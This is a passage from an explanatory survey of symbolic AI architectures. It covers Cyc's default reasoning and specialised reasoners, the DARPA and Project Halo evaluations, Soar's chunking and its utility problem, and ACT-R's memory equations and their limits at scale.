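Expressiveness moves part of the work from the people who write the knowledge to the computer that searches it. A program could look up the mouse and the moose in one step if a hundred million statements were stored, but to use the general rule, it has to follow links up the classification to check that neither group contains the other.

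The rule also depends on the classification being complete, since it draws a conclusion from the absence of a link. If an editor forgot to enter that mice are rodents, Cyc would conclude that no mouse is a rodent. Adding the link later would remove the false conclusion.

### Conclusions that later facts undo

In ordinary logic, new facts never cancel old conclusions, but with Cyc's defaults they can. Given that teachers usually spend the day sitting down and that Pat is a teacher, Cyc can conclude that Pat sits most of the day. Adding the fact that Pat teaches gym reverses that conclusion, and adding that Pat is recovering from an injury restores it.

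Cyc handles this by collecting arguments for and against each possible answer and applying further rules, such as preferring more specific statements, to choose between them. This adds to the search because, even after Cyc finds one good argument, there may be a better one on the other side. Levesque and Brachman noted that the best formal accounts of default reasoning made it even harder than reasoning without defaults.

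Defaults also weaken long arguments. If each step holds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a six-step argument holds about 94 per cent of the time and a hundred-step argument only 37 per cent. These figures are a rough guide, because real steps are not independent and some are true by definition. Cyc mostly cannot make even this estimate, because its developers dropped numerical certainties. They did so because dozens of people were inventing the numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a long chain of usually true steps can lead to an error, and suggest that a language model might serve as a check.

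Time causes a related difficulty, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A rule can state that after John gives Mary a book, Mary has it. But a logical system cannot infer that John is still alive, or that the book still has the same number of pages, unless something in the system implies that giving does not change these facts. With 1,000 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, specifying what does not change could take up to a million statements.

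The usual remedy is another default, that things stay as they were unless something is known to have changed them. Lenat and Marcus describe a graded version. Someone who owns a house today will probably still own it in three years, though this is less certain than that they will own it tomorrow, and a divorce lowers the odds further. The default removes the need for a million statements, but a fact about one event can now undo every conclusion drawn from the earlier state.

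### Over 1,100 specialised reasoners

The Cyc team at first wanted to represent all knowledge in one form and reason over it with one fast method. Lenat and Marcus describe this early assumption as a trap, and the team came to think that such a method probably does not exist. Cyc therefore holds knowledge at two levels. People write and read each statement in CycL at the "epistemological level". At the "heuristic level", the system can also keep copies of the statement in other forms, each suited to a program that does one kind of reasoning quickly.

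To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover, a program that can in principle apply to any statement in the language, might have to follow dozens of links from city to state to country and on to the galaxy. One of Cyc's specialised reasoners works out all the consequences of such chains beforehand and stores them, so it can answer in a single step. This uses more memory, because a chain of 25 places has 24 links but 300 pairs in which one place lies inside another.

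That reasoner is useful in many fields, since "part of", "ancestor of" and "earlier than" form chains too. Other reasoners are narrower. One solves sets of linear equations, one applies the quadratic formula, and one balances chemical equations.

For each problem, Cyc picks the most efficient reasoner that can make progress. It then makes what remains of the problem available to all the reasoners again, and continues until it has an answer or runs out of time. It interrupts reasoners that exceed their time estimates and skips those it predicts will be too slow. This is close to the time limit that Levesque and Brachman had criticised, and it likewise makes Cyc's conclusions depend on which reasoners it has and how long it may run.

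Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and about three dozen in 1998. *Cyc's Inference Engines*, a page on Cycorp's website in 2019, reports more than 1,100 and describes arguments "hundreds or even thousands of steps long in real time".

The general theorem prover remained as a last resort for problems that no specialist could handle. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat says that over decades, more than a million queries in a row had called on it and timed out. The team switched it off around 2013, and according to Lenat, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

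The footnote is strong evidence about general reasoning over a large and expressive knowledge base, because it comes from Cyc's founder and covers decades of use. It also means that Cyc can use a statement only in ways that someone has built a reasoner for, even though an editor can enter any statement that CycL can express.

### DARPA's trials and Project Halo

Two outside programmes tested Cyc against other systems. The first was High-Performance Knowledge Bases, a three-year, $34 million programme of the US military research agency DARPA that ended in 1999. Two groups of contractors built systems for problems in military planning and intelligence. Cycorp belonged to the group led by the company Teknowledge.

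One problem involved a fictional crisis in which Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz. The organisers published sample questions, such as what risks Iran would face. They generated the June 1998 test questions from templates with billions of possible variants, so nobody could prepare an answer to each one. For the first year's questions alone, Teknowledge and Cycorp added about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions to a knowledge base of slightly under a million.

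Another problem was to predict how quickly an army could repair or get around a damaged bridge. Cyc's general knowledge saved some work. A single rule, that people must control a device to use it, covered clearing rubble with a recovery vehicle, breaching a minefield with a mine plough, and cutting into a river bank with a bulldozer. But nobody had used Cyc for planning before, so Teknowledge also had to write a planner, which ran its own search over a much smaller set of possibilities.

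Project Halo, funded by the investment company Vulcan, produced the clearer measurements. Its six-month pilot began in 2002. The research institute SRI International, the German company Ontoprise and Cycorp each had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. The organisers then locked the systems away and released 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American students take for university credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations gave the systems no extra help. Three chemistry professors graded both the answers and the explanations.

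| Team | Multiple-choice answers correct | First run | Second run, after improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontoprise | About 70% | 2 hours | 9 minutes |
| SRI International | About 70% | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Cycorp | Slightly above 50% | Over 12 hours | About 27 hours |

Most correctness grades for the whole exam were above 40 per cent. The organisers compared this to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, slightly above the human average of 2.82. The result was better than they had expected, and it shows that hand-built logic could answer new questions in a narrow field, at a cost of about $10,000 per textbook page. However, people had to translate every question for the systems first.

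Cycorp's system came last overall, though not by much. Part of the gap in the multiple-choice section arose because, when it could not prove one option right, it tried to prove the others wrong and sometimes returned several letters, which earned no credit. It did slightly better than the other systems on the mainly quantitative questions. Its explanations scored worst, and some ran to more than 16 pages because they included every trivial step of arithmetic.

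The systems differed far more in speed than in score. In the second run, Cycorp's system took about 16 minutes per question and Ontoprise's about 5 seconds. Cycorp's knowledge base was roughly a hundred times larger than the others, which explains some of the difference, but the company could not show that the extra knowledge had improved its answers. Chemistry is a poor test of common sense, but some questions in one section of the exam required a little, and the organisers were surprised that Cyc did not do better on that section.

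The systems failed some questions even when they had the necessary knowledge. For example, all three contained enough knowledge to work out the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula, but none had a method for comparing two things in this way.

### Writing shortcuts by hand

Halo is too old to show how fast Cyc is now. Lenat and Marcus wrote in 2023 that Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments in seconds, but conceded that it is "often not fast enough". They explain that when Cyc gives the right answers in a new application but takes too long, the staff show its chain of reasoning to human experts and ask how they avoid such a cumbersome route. This often leads to a new reasoner, sometimes with its own notation. The reasoner for balancing chemical equations came about this way.

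This is the knowledge acquisition bottleneck again, except that people now have to supply shortcuts as well as facts. The shortcuts may even be harder to supply. Many experts can state a fact about their field, but for a shortcut, someone has to notice that it is needed and turn it into a working program.

The number of specialised reasoners in Cyc grew about as fast as its knowledge base, which suggests that the need for new ones did not fade. In 1998 Cyc had one reasoner for every 27,000 or so assertions, and the ratio was almost the same later, when it had 1,100 reasoners and about 30 million assertions. The match may be partly chance, because the counts come from different sources and years, and a reasoner for quadratic equations takes much less work to build than one for chains of places. The specialised reasoners made Cyc fast enough for particular jobs, including paid ones, but they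 did this by replacing much of the search problem with more hand work.

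## Learning new rules and the cost of finding them: Soar

When Cyc's reasoning took too long, its staff wrote new shortcuts by hand. Soar's founders designed their system to write its own by chunking, which stores the solution to a problem as a new rule. In 1990 chunking was the only way Soar learned, and the founders hoped it could support learning of every kind. But each new rule adds to what the program has to check, and the founders soon found tasks in which learning made Soar slower.

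### From an impasse to a new rule

Soar treats every task as a search through possible situations. An operator is an action that leads from one situation to another, such as sliding a tile in a puzzle. In each decision cycle, all the rules that match working memory first act in parallel, and this repeats until no more rules match. Some of these rules propose operators, and others add preferences, such as that one operator is better than another. A fixed procedure then reads the preferences, and if they single out one operator, Soar selects it and begins the next cycle.

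If there is no proposal, or if the preferences tie or conflict, Soar has reached an impasse. It opens a subgoal to resolve the impasse and works on it with the same decision cycle and rules. As Laird explains, Soar adds a description of the impasse to working memory so that rules can respond to the reason for it. Work on a subgoal can reach an impasse too, but usually only three or four goals are open at once.

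The eight puzzle shows how this leads to a new rule. Suppose the blank cell is in the top left corner, where tile 1 belongs. Tile 1 is just below it, and tile 2 is to its right, already in its final place. Either tile could slide into the corner. The program's rules propose both moves but do not say which is better, so there is a tie. In the subgoal, three rules act in turn:

1. The first finds that tile 1 would move into its final place, and gives that move a score of +1.
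2. The second finds that tile 2 would leave its final place, and gives that move a score of −1.
3. The third compares the scores and adds a preference for moving tile 1.

The preference breaks the tie. Soar then traces backwards from it to find out what it depended on. The third rule used the two scores, but these existed only inside the subgoal, so Soar goes back further, to the facts that the first two rules examined. Those facts were in working memory before the impasse: the two proposed moves, the position of the blank, and the current and final positions of both tiles. They become the conditions of the new rule, and the preference becomes its action. Soar also replaces the particular tiles and cells with variables. In English, the result is roughly:

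*If one move would put a tile into its final place and another would take a tile out of its final place, prefer the first.*

The next time this choice comes up, the new rule acts in the first phase of the cycle and there is no impasse. The rule is general because Soar left out everything the subgoal's rules had not examined, including the other six tiles. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, calculated that five rules of this kind cover every choice between two moves in the puzzle. If each rule described one complete position instead, Soar would need about eight million rules.

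### Learning that slowed Soar down

Searching through and matching learned rules can take more computation than the rules save, which researchers call the utility problem. Tambe and colleagues measured it in Soar by running eight small tasks before and after learning. They counted the actions the rules carried out and measured Soar's matching time per action.

| Task | Actions: times fewer | Time per action: times longer | Total matching time (before learning = 1) | Rules learned |
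|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 6.59 | 25 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Two queens | 5.21 | 17 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Grid | 13.54 | 17 | 1.2 | 14 |
| Eight puzzle | 6.53 | 6.7 | 1.01 | 11 |
| Farmer | 11.09 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 14 |
| Water jug | 9.13 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 11 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.20 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 4 |
| Syllogisms | 11.59 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 10 |

Learning reduced the number of actions in every task. In the bottom four, total matching time fell to a fifth or less. In the top four it rose, although it barely changed for the eight puzzle. The worst case was the magic square, where the program fills a 3×3 square so that all rows, columns and diagonals have the same sum. After learning five new rules, Soar needed 6.59 times fewer actions but spent 25 times as long on each, so the task took about four times as long.

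The table understates the problem for the top four tasks. Tambe and colleagues had shrunk these puzzles because at full size they would have become intractable after learning. The queens puzzle, which usually involves eight queens on a chessboard, became two queens on a 3×3 board. But of the several dozen tasks that people had programmed in Soar up to then, only these four had the problem, though three more cases turned up after the study.

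### One rule, 340 partial matches

A system that slows down after learning three or five rules does not have too many rules. The trouble was that single rules took a great deal of work to match. In the grid task, Soar has to find a route from one point to another. After solving a problem that took four steps, it learned a rule like this:

*If you are at x, and x connects to y, y to z, z to w, and w to the destination, prefer moving to y.*

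The rule works for any two points joined by a four-step path, anywhere on the grid. But before Soar can apply it, the matcher (the part of the program that compares rules with working memory) must find the possible values of y, z and w. Each point has four neighbours, so there are 4 candidates for the first step, 16 for the first two, 64 for the first three and 256 for all four, or 340 partial matches in total. Soar produced only four per step when it solved the problem without the rule. Most of the extra work is useless, because the 256 paths lead to only 25 different points. The number of partial matches also grows exponentially with the length of the route, so a ten-step version of the rule would produce about 1.4 million.

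Soar had not searched all those paths when it first solved the problem, because preferences kept it on a promising one. The matcher cannot use preferences or any other knowledge to stop early, so it looks for every possible match. Chunking had therefore moved the search out of problem solving, where Soar's knowledge could guide it, and into the matcher.

In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom trace much of this cost to the learning procedure's omission of rules that only guided the search. The procedure omits them to keep the new rule general, but in the grid task they had kept the search small. Omitting them had seemed safe because they affect how fast Soar finds a solution, but not whether the solution is correct.

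### Cheaper rules that cover less

A better matcher could not fully solve the problem. Matching one of these rules is NP-hard in the worst case, so every known method can take exponentially long. Tambe and colleagues found that poor ordering of the rules' conditions accounted for half to three-quarters of the matching work in the four bad tasks, but computing the best order could take up to an hour for a single rule. They also rejected a time limit on matching, because it might cut off a rule that controls an important device at a critical moment.

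They instead restricted the language in which people write Soar programs, trading expressiveness for speed much as Levesque and Brachman had recommended for logic. Under the restriction, an attribute can have only one value at a time. A point on the grid can no longer be "connected" to four others, so it has separate attributes for the points above, below, to the left and to the right. The rule that Soar learns then describes a particular route, such as up, right, up, right, and needs only four partial matches.

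That rule is useful only when the destination is at the end of that route. To reach all 25 points, Soar has to learn 25 rules, but together they need only 100 partial matches instead of 340. For ten-step routes, Soar has to learn 121 rules instead of one, but together they need only 1,210 partial matches instead of 1.4 million.

The restriction worked in all four bad tasks. After learning, the magic square took 2.7 seconds with it and 18.7 without it. The eight puzzle took 8.9 seconds instead of 34.6, although Soar had to learn 86 rules to cover what 11 had covered before.

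The saving is smaller when no two routes lead to the same place, as in a branching tree. If Soar has to learn every branch separately, the many specific rules can take as much computation as the single general one. Programmers also can no longer store the blocks on a table, for example, as a simple collection. They have to arrange them in a list or a similar structure that the program steps through item by item. Tambe and colleagues converted the Soar version of R1, with about 450 rules, in two working days, though they had expected it to take a week or two. That was an easy case, because the program used only four such collections and had never learned a rule that took a lot of computation.

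Kim and Rosenbloom later found a remedy that doesn't change the language. Their version of the learning procedure keeps the information that guided the original search, and they proved that using a rule learned this way never takes more computation than the problem solving it replaces. These rules are also somewhat more specific than ordinary chunks, though less so than rules learned under the restriction.

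A system needs more rules when each one is specific, and the number of rules can itself slow the system, which is the other half of the utility problem. In the grid task, 142 rules more than doubled the time per action, even though each rule took little computation. Tambe and colleagues thought that parallel computers might handle this growth, but they had tested only small programs.

### A hundred thousand learned rules

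In 1992, Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell described the first large test, in which a Soar program learned 10,112 rules while working out how to send messages to people in an organisation. The number of partial matches per decision did not grow, but the time per decision rose from about 1.3 to 1.75 seconds, and the researchers could not explain why.

The likely answer is how Soar's matcher works. It uses the Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy developed in the 1970s. A naive matcher would compare every rule with all of working memory in every cycle, but Rete keeps its earlier results and processes only what has changed. Suppose a rule has the conditions "x is on y, y is left of z, and z is red". Rete keeps a list of the facts that fit each condition, and another list of the combinations that satisfy the first two together. When a program adds the fact that block B3 is red, Rete only needs to compare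 B3 with the stored combinations. Rules that begin with the same conditions also share the lists for them.

If the list of combinations is empty, a new red block cannot complete the rule, but Rete still checks the list. One wasted check takes almost no time. *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (Doorenbos, 1995) reported that with 100,000 rules, each change to working memory caused an average of about 6,300 wasted checks and only 14 useful ones. Wasted checks produce no partial matches, so the 1992 count would not have included them.

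Earlier researchers had not seen this because they had studied programs that people wrote. A change to working memory in those programs typically affected only 20 to 30 rules, whether the program had a hundred rules or a thousand. Programmers tend to divide a problem into small parts and write a few rules for each, and the rules for one part don't test facts about another. Learned rules are not divided this way. In one of Doorenbos's programs, every learned rule had a condition about the current task, so a change of task affected all of them. With 100,000 rules, an average change affected on the order of 10,000.

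Doorenbos solved this by disconnecting a check from the network while one of its lists is empty and reconnecting it when something arrives. This reduced wasted checks from about 6,300 per change to about one for every two changes and made matching 126 times as fast on average.

The method improved in stages. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) reported a program with 113,938 learned rules, then the most in any production system. At that point, two programs could pass 100,000 rules without slowing down much. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (Doorenbos, 1994) reported the same for five of seven programs. In Doorenbos's 1995 thesis, matching time for six of the seven no longer grew in proportion to the number of rules, and one of the six learned more than a million rules without a significant increase in matching time.

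The thesis also compared how fast each program solved problems before and after learning. In the table, a figure above 1 means learning made the program faster.

| Program and job | Rules at the start | Rules learned | Speed after learning, ordinary Rete | Speed after learning, improved Rete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler: put parts on circuit boards | 293 | 105,015 | 0.49 | 4.33 |
| Dispatcher: send messages in an organisation | 1,953 | 113,938 | 0.72 | 3.40 |
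| Merle: schedule a windscreen factory | 624 | 105,699 | 0.09 | 1.54 |
| Sched: schedule jobs on two machines | 418 | 116,968 | 0.06 | 1.29 |
| SCA-Fixed: learn categories, using features in a fixed order | 48 | 154,251 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| SCA-Random: learn categories, using features in random order | 48 | 119,902 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Radar: classify aircraft | 341 | 105,207 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary matcher, learning slowed down all seven programs, five of them more than tenfold. With the improved matcher, learning sped up four programs but still slowed down the other three, where it was meant to improve classification accuracy, not speed.

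Doorenbos could not guarantee such results for every program, and conjectured that nobody could without knowing in advance what rules a program would learn or restricting its language so severely that most tasks became hard to express. But other people had written six of the seven programs, without this test in mind. By 1995, the number of rules was no longer a serious obstacle in practice. If that number had been what held Soar back, its programs should have become much broader soon afterwards.

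### More rules about the same job

The seven programs suggest that learned rules can be too specific to help with new problems. All of Dispatcher's 113,938 learned rules concern messages within one invented organisation of 61 people. Assembler learned seven rules per slot from 300 circuit boards with 50 slots each. Its most important rules identify the right slot for a part on one particular board, so they don't help with a board it has not seen. Its fourfold gain in speed came from boards it had already assembled once.

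Chunking mainly makes a program faster at what it can already do. In the 1992 test, Doorenbos and colleagues gave Dispatcher the same ten problems at different stages of its training. The number of decisions it needed fell steeply at first and then more and more slowly, as people's times do when they practise a skill. This practice does not teach a message dispatcher to schedule a factory. Somebody has to describe the new job, including the possible situations, the available operators and what counts as success, as programmers had to do for GPS in the 1950s.

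Soar programs can also take in information from outside. More than a third of Dispatcher's first 10,112 learned rules were answers it had looked up in a database and memorised. When Sched could not choose which job to schedule next, it prompted a human supervisor to choose. The two SCA programs learned from labelled examples, as neural networks do, but stored what they learned far less compactly. SCA-Random created 119,902 rules from 120,000 examples. Each of these programs could learn only within a framework people had written for one task.

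These programs show that a system can gain a hundred thousand rules and still do only one task. They don't show how broad Soar could have become, because Doorenbos was testing the matcher and did not try to build a broad system.

### Simulated pilots

Soar's best-known practical success was TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft in training exercises. Developers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began work on it in 1992. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes its largest test, a military exercise called Synthetic Theater of War 1997. TacAir-Soar flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft during the 48-hour continuous exercise. The simulated pilots carried out complex plans in real time, coordinated with people and other simulated forces, and accepted new orders in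 flight. The US Navy and Air Force each installed the system at a research site.

Earlier versions had also taken part in limited air-combat simulations against expert human pilots. This evidence shows that a rule-based system could handle a demanding job for two days at a scale that mattered to its users, though it doesn't measure how well the program fought. The job was a much harder test than the eight puzzle, and Soar was well suited to it because it could switch between following long-term plans and responding to sudden events.

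After five years' work, the program's knowledge covered only flying aeroplanes. The developers used the same architecture to build a separate program, RWA-Soar, for helicopters. Both programs used the same decision cycle, but each kind of aircraft needed its own description of what a competent pilot does.

Chunking was hard to use in simulated pilots because a learned rule could make a pilot freeze in the middle of a fight. Kim and Rosenbloom note that autonomous real-time systems had to disable this kind of learning until there was a firm limit on the computation a learned rule could require. With learning off, a program has only the rules its developers gave it, which brings back the knowledge acquisition bottleneck that Cyc had faced.

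Military simulation remained a market for the technology. SoarTech (2022), the company that set out to bring TacAir-Soar into the armed forces, advertises AITeamMATE, which builds on TacAir-Soar and supplies computer-controlled characters for training and games.

### What Soar still lacks

By 2022, Soar had several kinds of memory and learning besides chunking, but its co-founder Laird still described important abilities as incomplete. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) summarises two of the gaps. Soar's reasoning about its own thinking is partial and mostly about which action to take. Soar also has no built-in intrinsic reward, a signal based on the system's own assessment of how things are going, so a programmer has to specify what counts as success in each task before Soar can learn from rewards. An experimental version generated such a signal by assessing its own situation,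 but this has not become part of the standard architecture.

Both gaps affect breadth. An impasse indicates that Soar lacks the knowledge to make a particular choice, but not that its whole description of a task is wrong or leaves out something important. A person usually has to notice and fix those problems.

Rosenbloom, another of Soar's founders, later built a different architecture, Sigma. Soar's rules test whether a fact is in working memory, which is awkward for a blurred image that probably shows an aeroplane but might show a bird. Sigma is based on factor graphs, networks that break a large calculation about many uncertain quantities into small local ones. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), Sigma passes both probabilities and symbolic constraints through such a network as messages, and bases its decisions on the resulting beliefs. This choice suggests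 that Rosenbloom wanted uncertainty built into the basic mechanism. Adding it to a rule system afterwards, as Soar's developers have done with numerical preferences, means making two different mechanisms work together.

Researchers still use Soar, and some now pair it with language models. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses a language model to write Soar's rules. *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system, uses one when Soar reaches an impasse, meaning that its own rules cannot settle a choice. The program sends the model a description of the impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. In its original design, Soar could resolve an impasse only with knowledge that it already had or that its programmers had given it a way to look up. *CogRec* keeps the decision cycle and chunking but gets the missing knowledge from a model that learned it from text.

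## Memory equations and one model per task: ACT-R

John Anderson and his colleagues wanted ACT-R to behave like a person, even matching the tenths of a second people take to recall a fact, whereas Soar's developers mainly wanted capable programs. ACT-R's memory equations match human behavior well in laboratory tasks, but they work less well when a model has to know thousands of facts. Each new task also usually needs a new model.

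### One rule at a time

ACT-R consists of modules that work in parallel, including modules for vision, hand movements, the current goal and declarative memory, which stores facts. Each module has one or more buffers, each holding a single item. The rules can test only the contents of the buffers. In each cycle of about 50 milliseconds, one rule runs. It can change a buffer or send a request to a module, for instance to find a fact or press a key.

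Suppose someone has memorised sentences such as "The hippie is in the park" and now has to judge whether a sentence on a screen was one of them. A simple ACT-R model would work like this:

1. The vision module reads the words, and rules copy "hippie" and "park" into the goal buffer.
2. A rule asks declarative memory for a fact about the hippie.
3. Declarative memory returns the most active fact that fits the request.
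4. If the place in that fact is the park, a rule presses the key for "yes". If it is another place, a different rule presses "no".

ACT-R can also learn new rules by merging two that act one after the other, skipping any memory retrieval in between. The new rule starts with a low score, so it takes over only after ACT-R has created it several times, much as people speed up gradually with practice.

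The buffers hold so little that a model often has to store intermediate results in declarative memory and retrieve them later. Laird considers this limit useful for modelling human short-term memory but a handicap for building complex agents. For practical applications, modellers often add buffers designed for the task.

### From past use to retrieval time

Every fact has an activation, which estimates how likely the model is to need it now. Douglass and Myers, in *Concurrent Knowledge Activation Calculation in Large Declarative Memories*, set out the equations. The first gives the base-level activation *B*, which depends on how often and how recently the model has used the fact:

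`B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))`

Here *t₁* to *tₙ* are the seconds since each of the *n* past uses, *d* is the decay rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. With *d* at 0.5, a fact used 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago has a sum of 0.316 + 0.100 + 0.032 = 0.448, whose logarithm is about −0.8.

The second equation adds the effect of context, called spreading activation:

`A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + WₘSₘ`

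*A* is the fact's total activation, and the *m* cues are the items the model is attending to, such as "hippie" and "park". *Wⱼ* is the attention given to cue *j*, usually an equal share of a fixed total. *Sⱼ* is how strongly that cue is associated with the fact, and is zero if they are unrelated.

Activation then determines how long retrieval takes (*T*, in seconds) and how likely it is to succeed (*P*):

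`T = F × e^(−A)`
`P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))`

*F* is a scaling factor, *e* is about 2.718, *τ* is the threshold below which retrieval usually fails, and *s* is the amount of random noise. With *F* at 1 and no helpful cues, retrieving the fact in the example takes 2.2 seconds. If the model uses the fact once more, retrieving it a second later takes 0.7 seconds. If the fact instead goes unused for an hour, its activation falls to −3.0 and retrieval would take 21 seconds, though with most thresholds it would fail.

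### The hippie in the park

The sentence task comes from an experiment Anderson published in 1974. People memorised 26 sentences, each of which put a person in a place. Some people and places appeared in only one sentence, others in two or three. They had studied half of the test sentences, and the other half recombined the same people and places. The more facts people had learned about the hippie or the park, the longer they took to answer. Psychologists call this the fan effect, and the number of facts linked to a cue is its fan.

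ACT-R explains the fan effect by making each association weaker as the fan grows:

`Sⱼ = S − ln(f + 1)`

Here *f* is the fan of cue *j*, and *S* is the maximum strength of association, which the *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005) describes as "a parameter to be estimated". *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R*, by Fisher, Fegley and colleagues, lists the values in the tutorial's model of this experiment. *S* is 1.6, *F* is 0.63, base-level activation is 0, and everything other than retrieval, such as reading and pressing the key, takes 0.845 seconds. If the person and the place each appear in one sentence, the activation of a studied fact is 1.6 − ln 2, or 0.91. Retrieval then takes 0.25 seconds, and the full response takes 1.10 seconds.

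The table compares such calculations with people's average times, in seconds, for sentences in which the person and the place had the same fan.

| Fan | Studied sentence: people | Studied sentence: model | New sentence: people | New sentence: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.47 | 1.41 |

The model's predictions are never more than 0.06 seconds off. It also explains why people reject a new sentence more slowly than they accept an old one. With a new sentence, the model retrieves a fact that matches only one of the two cues, so the fact gets half the support and takes longer to retrieve. Modellers chose *S* and *F* to fit the data, but reproducing this whole pattern with two adjustable numbers is still a good result. However, Pyke, Rutledge-Taylor and Lang presented data on interference between memories in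 the fan effect that ACT-R could not explain without changes.

### When more knowledge makes a cue useless

The formula for association strength, *S* − ln(*f* + 1), awkwardly becomes negative once a cue is linked to enough facts. It reaches zero when *f* equals e^*S* − 1. With *S* at 1.6, that is 3.95, so a cue linked to four facts already has a negative strength. With *S* at 3, the strength becomes negative at 20 facts, and with *S* at 5, at 148.

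A negative strength means that thinking about the hippie makes facts about the hippie harder to remember. ACT-R's software by default sets negative spreading activation to zero, which prevents this, but then thinking about the hippie does not help either. Most people know far more than 148 things about their mother and can still use her name to recall where she lives.

Fisher and colleagues removed the software's cut-off and simulated much larger fans. With the tutorial's settings, accuracy fell from 100 to 50 per cent at a fan of four, because the model could no longer retrieve anything and had to guess. Adding noise made the decline gradual, but accuracy for studied sentences sometimes fell well below 50 per cent, even to zero, before returning to the guessing level. With many facts about the hippie in memory, the model tended to retrieve the wrong one and answer "no". Response times stayed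 between about 0.9 and 1.6 seconds, plausible for people, so someone checking only response times would have missed the problem.

Keeping a cue with 10,000 facts useful would require raising *S* to about 9.2, but the model would then retrieve studied facts almost instantly. Restoring the times in the table would require making *F* about 2,000 times larger, and the retrieval needed to reject a new sentence would then take 18 seconds instead of 0.4.

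It is hard to test people at such fans in the laboratory. An experiment with a fan of *f* needs at least 2*f*² sentences so that there are enough to recombine. At two seconds per sentence and one to three rounds of study, a fan of 25 takes between 40 minutes and two hours to learn, and a fan of 100 takes 11 to 33 hours. Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit for one session at a fan of 10 to 15. Most experiments have stopped at a fan of four, so the evidence for the equation comes from cases where people know very little about each thing.

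### Large memories on real computers

The retrieval times above are predictions about people. The time a computer needs to calculate them also matters if a model has to work with people or equipment in real time.

In 2009, a group led by the US Air Force Research Laboratory was using ACT-R to build a simulated drone pilot that had to exchange messages with two human teammates during a 40-minute reconnaissance mission. The developers expected it to need 10,000 to 15,000 words and phrases. In *Large Declarative Memories in ACT-R*, Douglass, Ball and Rodgers report that their computer ran out of memory after loading 30 per cent of WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. In a test with simple entries for nouns, ACT-R loaded 20,000 facts in under 3 seconds and 80,000 in 103 seconds, but could not load 240,000.

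They moved the facts to an external database. Connecting to it took about a tenth of a second, whatever its size. But for this test they switched off the calculation of activation, which was the harder part. An early version of the pilot's language model had relied on spreading activation alone to recognise words. This was unworkable even with only 2,500 words, because ACT-R had to calculate the activation of every word each time. The developers went back to requiring an exact match or, failing that, a match on the first letter.

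Douglass and Myers later included activation in their measurements. They filled ACT-R's memory with pairs of synonyms from a thesaurus and compared it with their own version, which calculated activations in parallel on an eight-core computer. The times are averages for ten retrievals.

| Synonym pairs in memory | ACT-R (seconds) | Parallel version (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 53,560 | 3.22 | 0.44 |
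| 77,313 | 6.00 | 0.64 |
| 145,073 | 18.63 | 1.21 |
| 318,435 | 86.39 | 2.65 |
| 1,281,763 | No result | 10.90 |

With six times as many pairs, ACT-R took 27 times as long. The parallel version found the same synonyms, and its time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the memory. Newer computers would shorten all these times, but a memory 24 times as large would still take about 24 times the work. The cues also show the problem with large fans. *S* was 5.0, but the cue "heavy" had a fan of 249, so its strength was about −0.5.

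Soar's developers got much faster results by leaving out spreading activation, the part of ACT-R's theory that explains the fan effect. In *Towards Efficiently Supporting Large Symbolic Declarative Memories*, Derbinsky, Laird and Smith loaded all of WordNet, more than 820,000 facts, and retrieved items in under 0.3 milliseconds. Their method ranks facts by how recently the system used them, so each retrieval changes the score of only one fact. Spreading activation, which they left for future research, can change scores throughout memory when the context changes.

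### A new model for each task

ACT-R supplies the cycle, the modules and the equations, and for each task a modeller writes the rules, enters the facts and sets some of the parameters. The model that judges sentences about hippies therefore cannot solve equations or drive a car. Laird notes that many ACT-R agents also have extra modules for a particular task, such as buffers for the intermediate results of language processing.

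The parameters vary too. *S* was 1.6 in the model of the fan effect and 5.0 in the thesaurus test, and *F* was 0.63 in the fan effect model, although its default is 1. These values are hard to choose well because people change from moment to moment. To estimate ACT-R's memory parameters from behaviour, *Capturing Dynamic Performance in a Cognitive Model* (van der Velde, Sense and colleagues, 2022) linked ACT-R's memory to the linear ballistic accumulator, a simpler mathematical model of how people choose between responses.

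Little published evidence exists on how many hours a model takes to build, so the effort needed for a new task is harder to estimate than the effort needed for an assertion in Cyc. The drone pilot, which filled one seat in a three-person simulation, gives some idea. Four organisations worked on the project, and the pilot needed components for understanding and producing language, keeping track of the conversation and the situation, and flying the drone.

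Work on the language component also led Ball, in *Explorations in ACT-R Based Cognitive Modeling*, to propose extending ACT-R itself so that a category could inherit properties from several others at once. If a demanding task requires changes to the fixed design, less of that design carries over from one task to the next. The equations and the timing of the cycle do carry over, but the rules are mostly specific to a task. The rules are also tied to ACT-R. Laird says there is no automatic or even straightforward way to convert a program between ACT-R and Soar, although the two are similar.

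### The Newell Test

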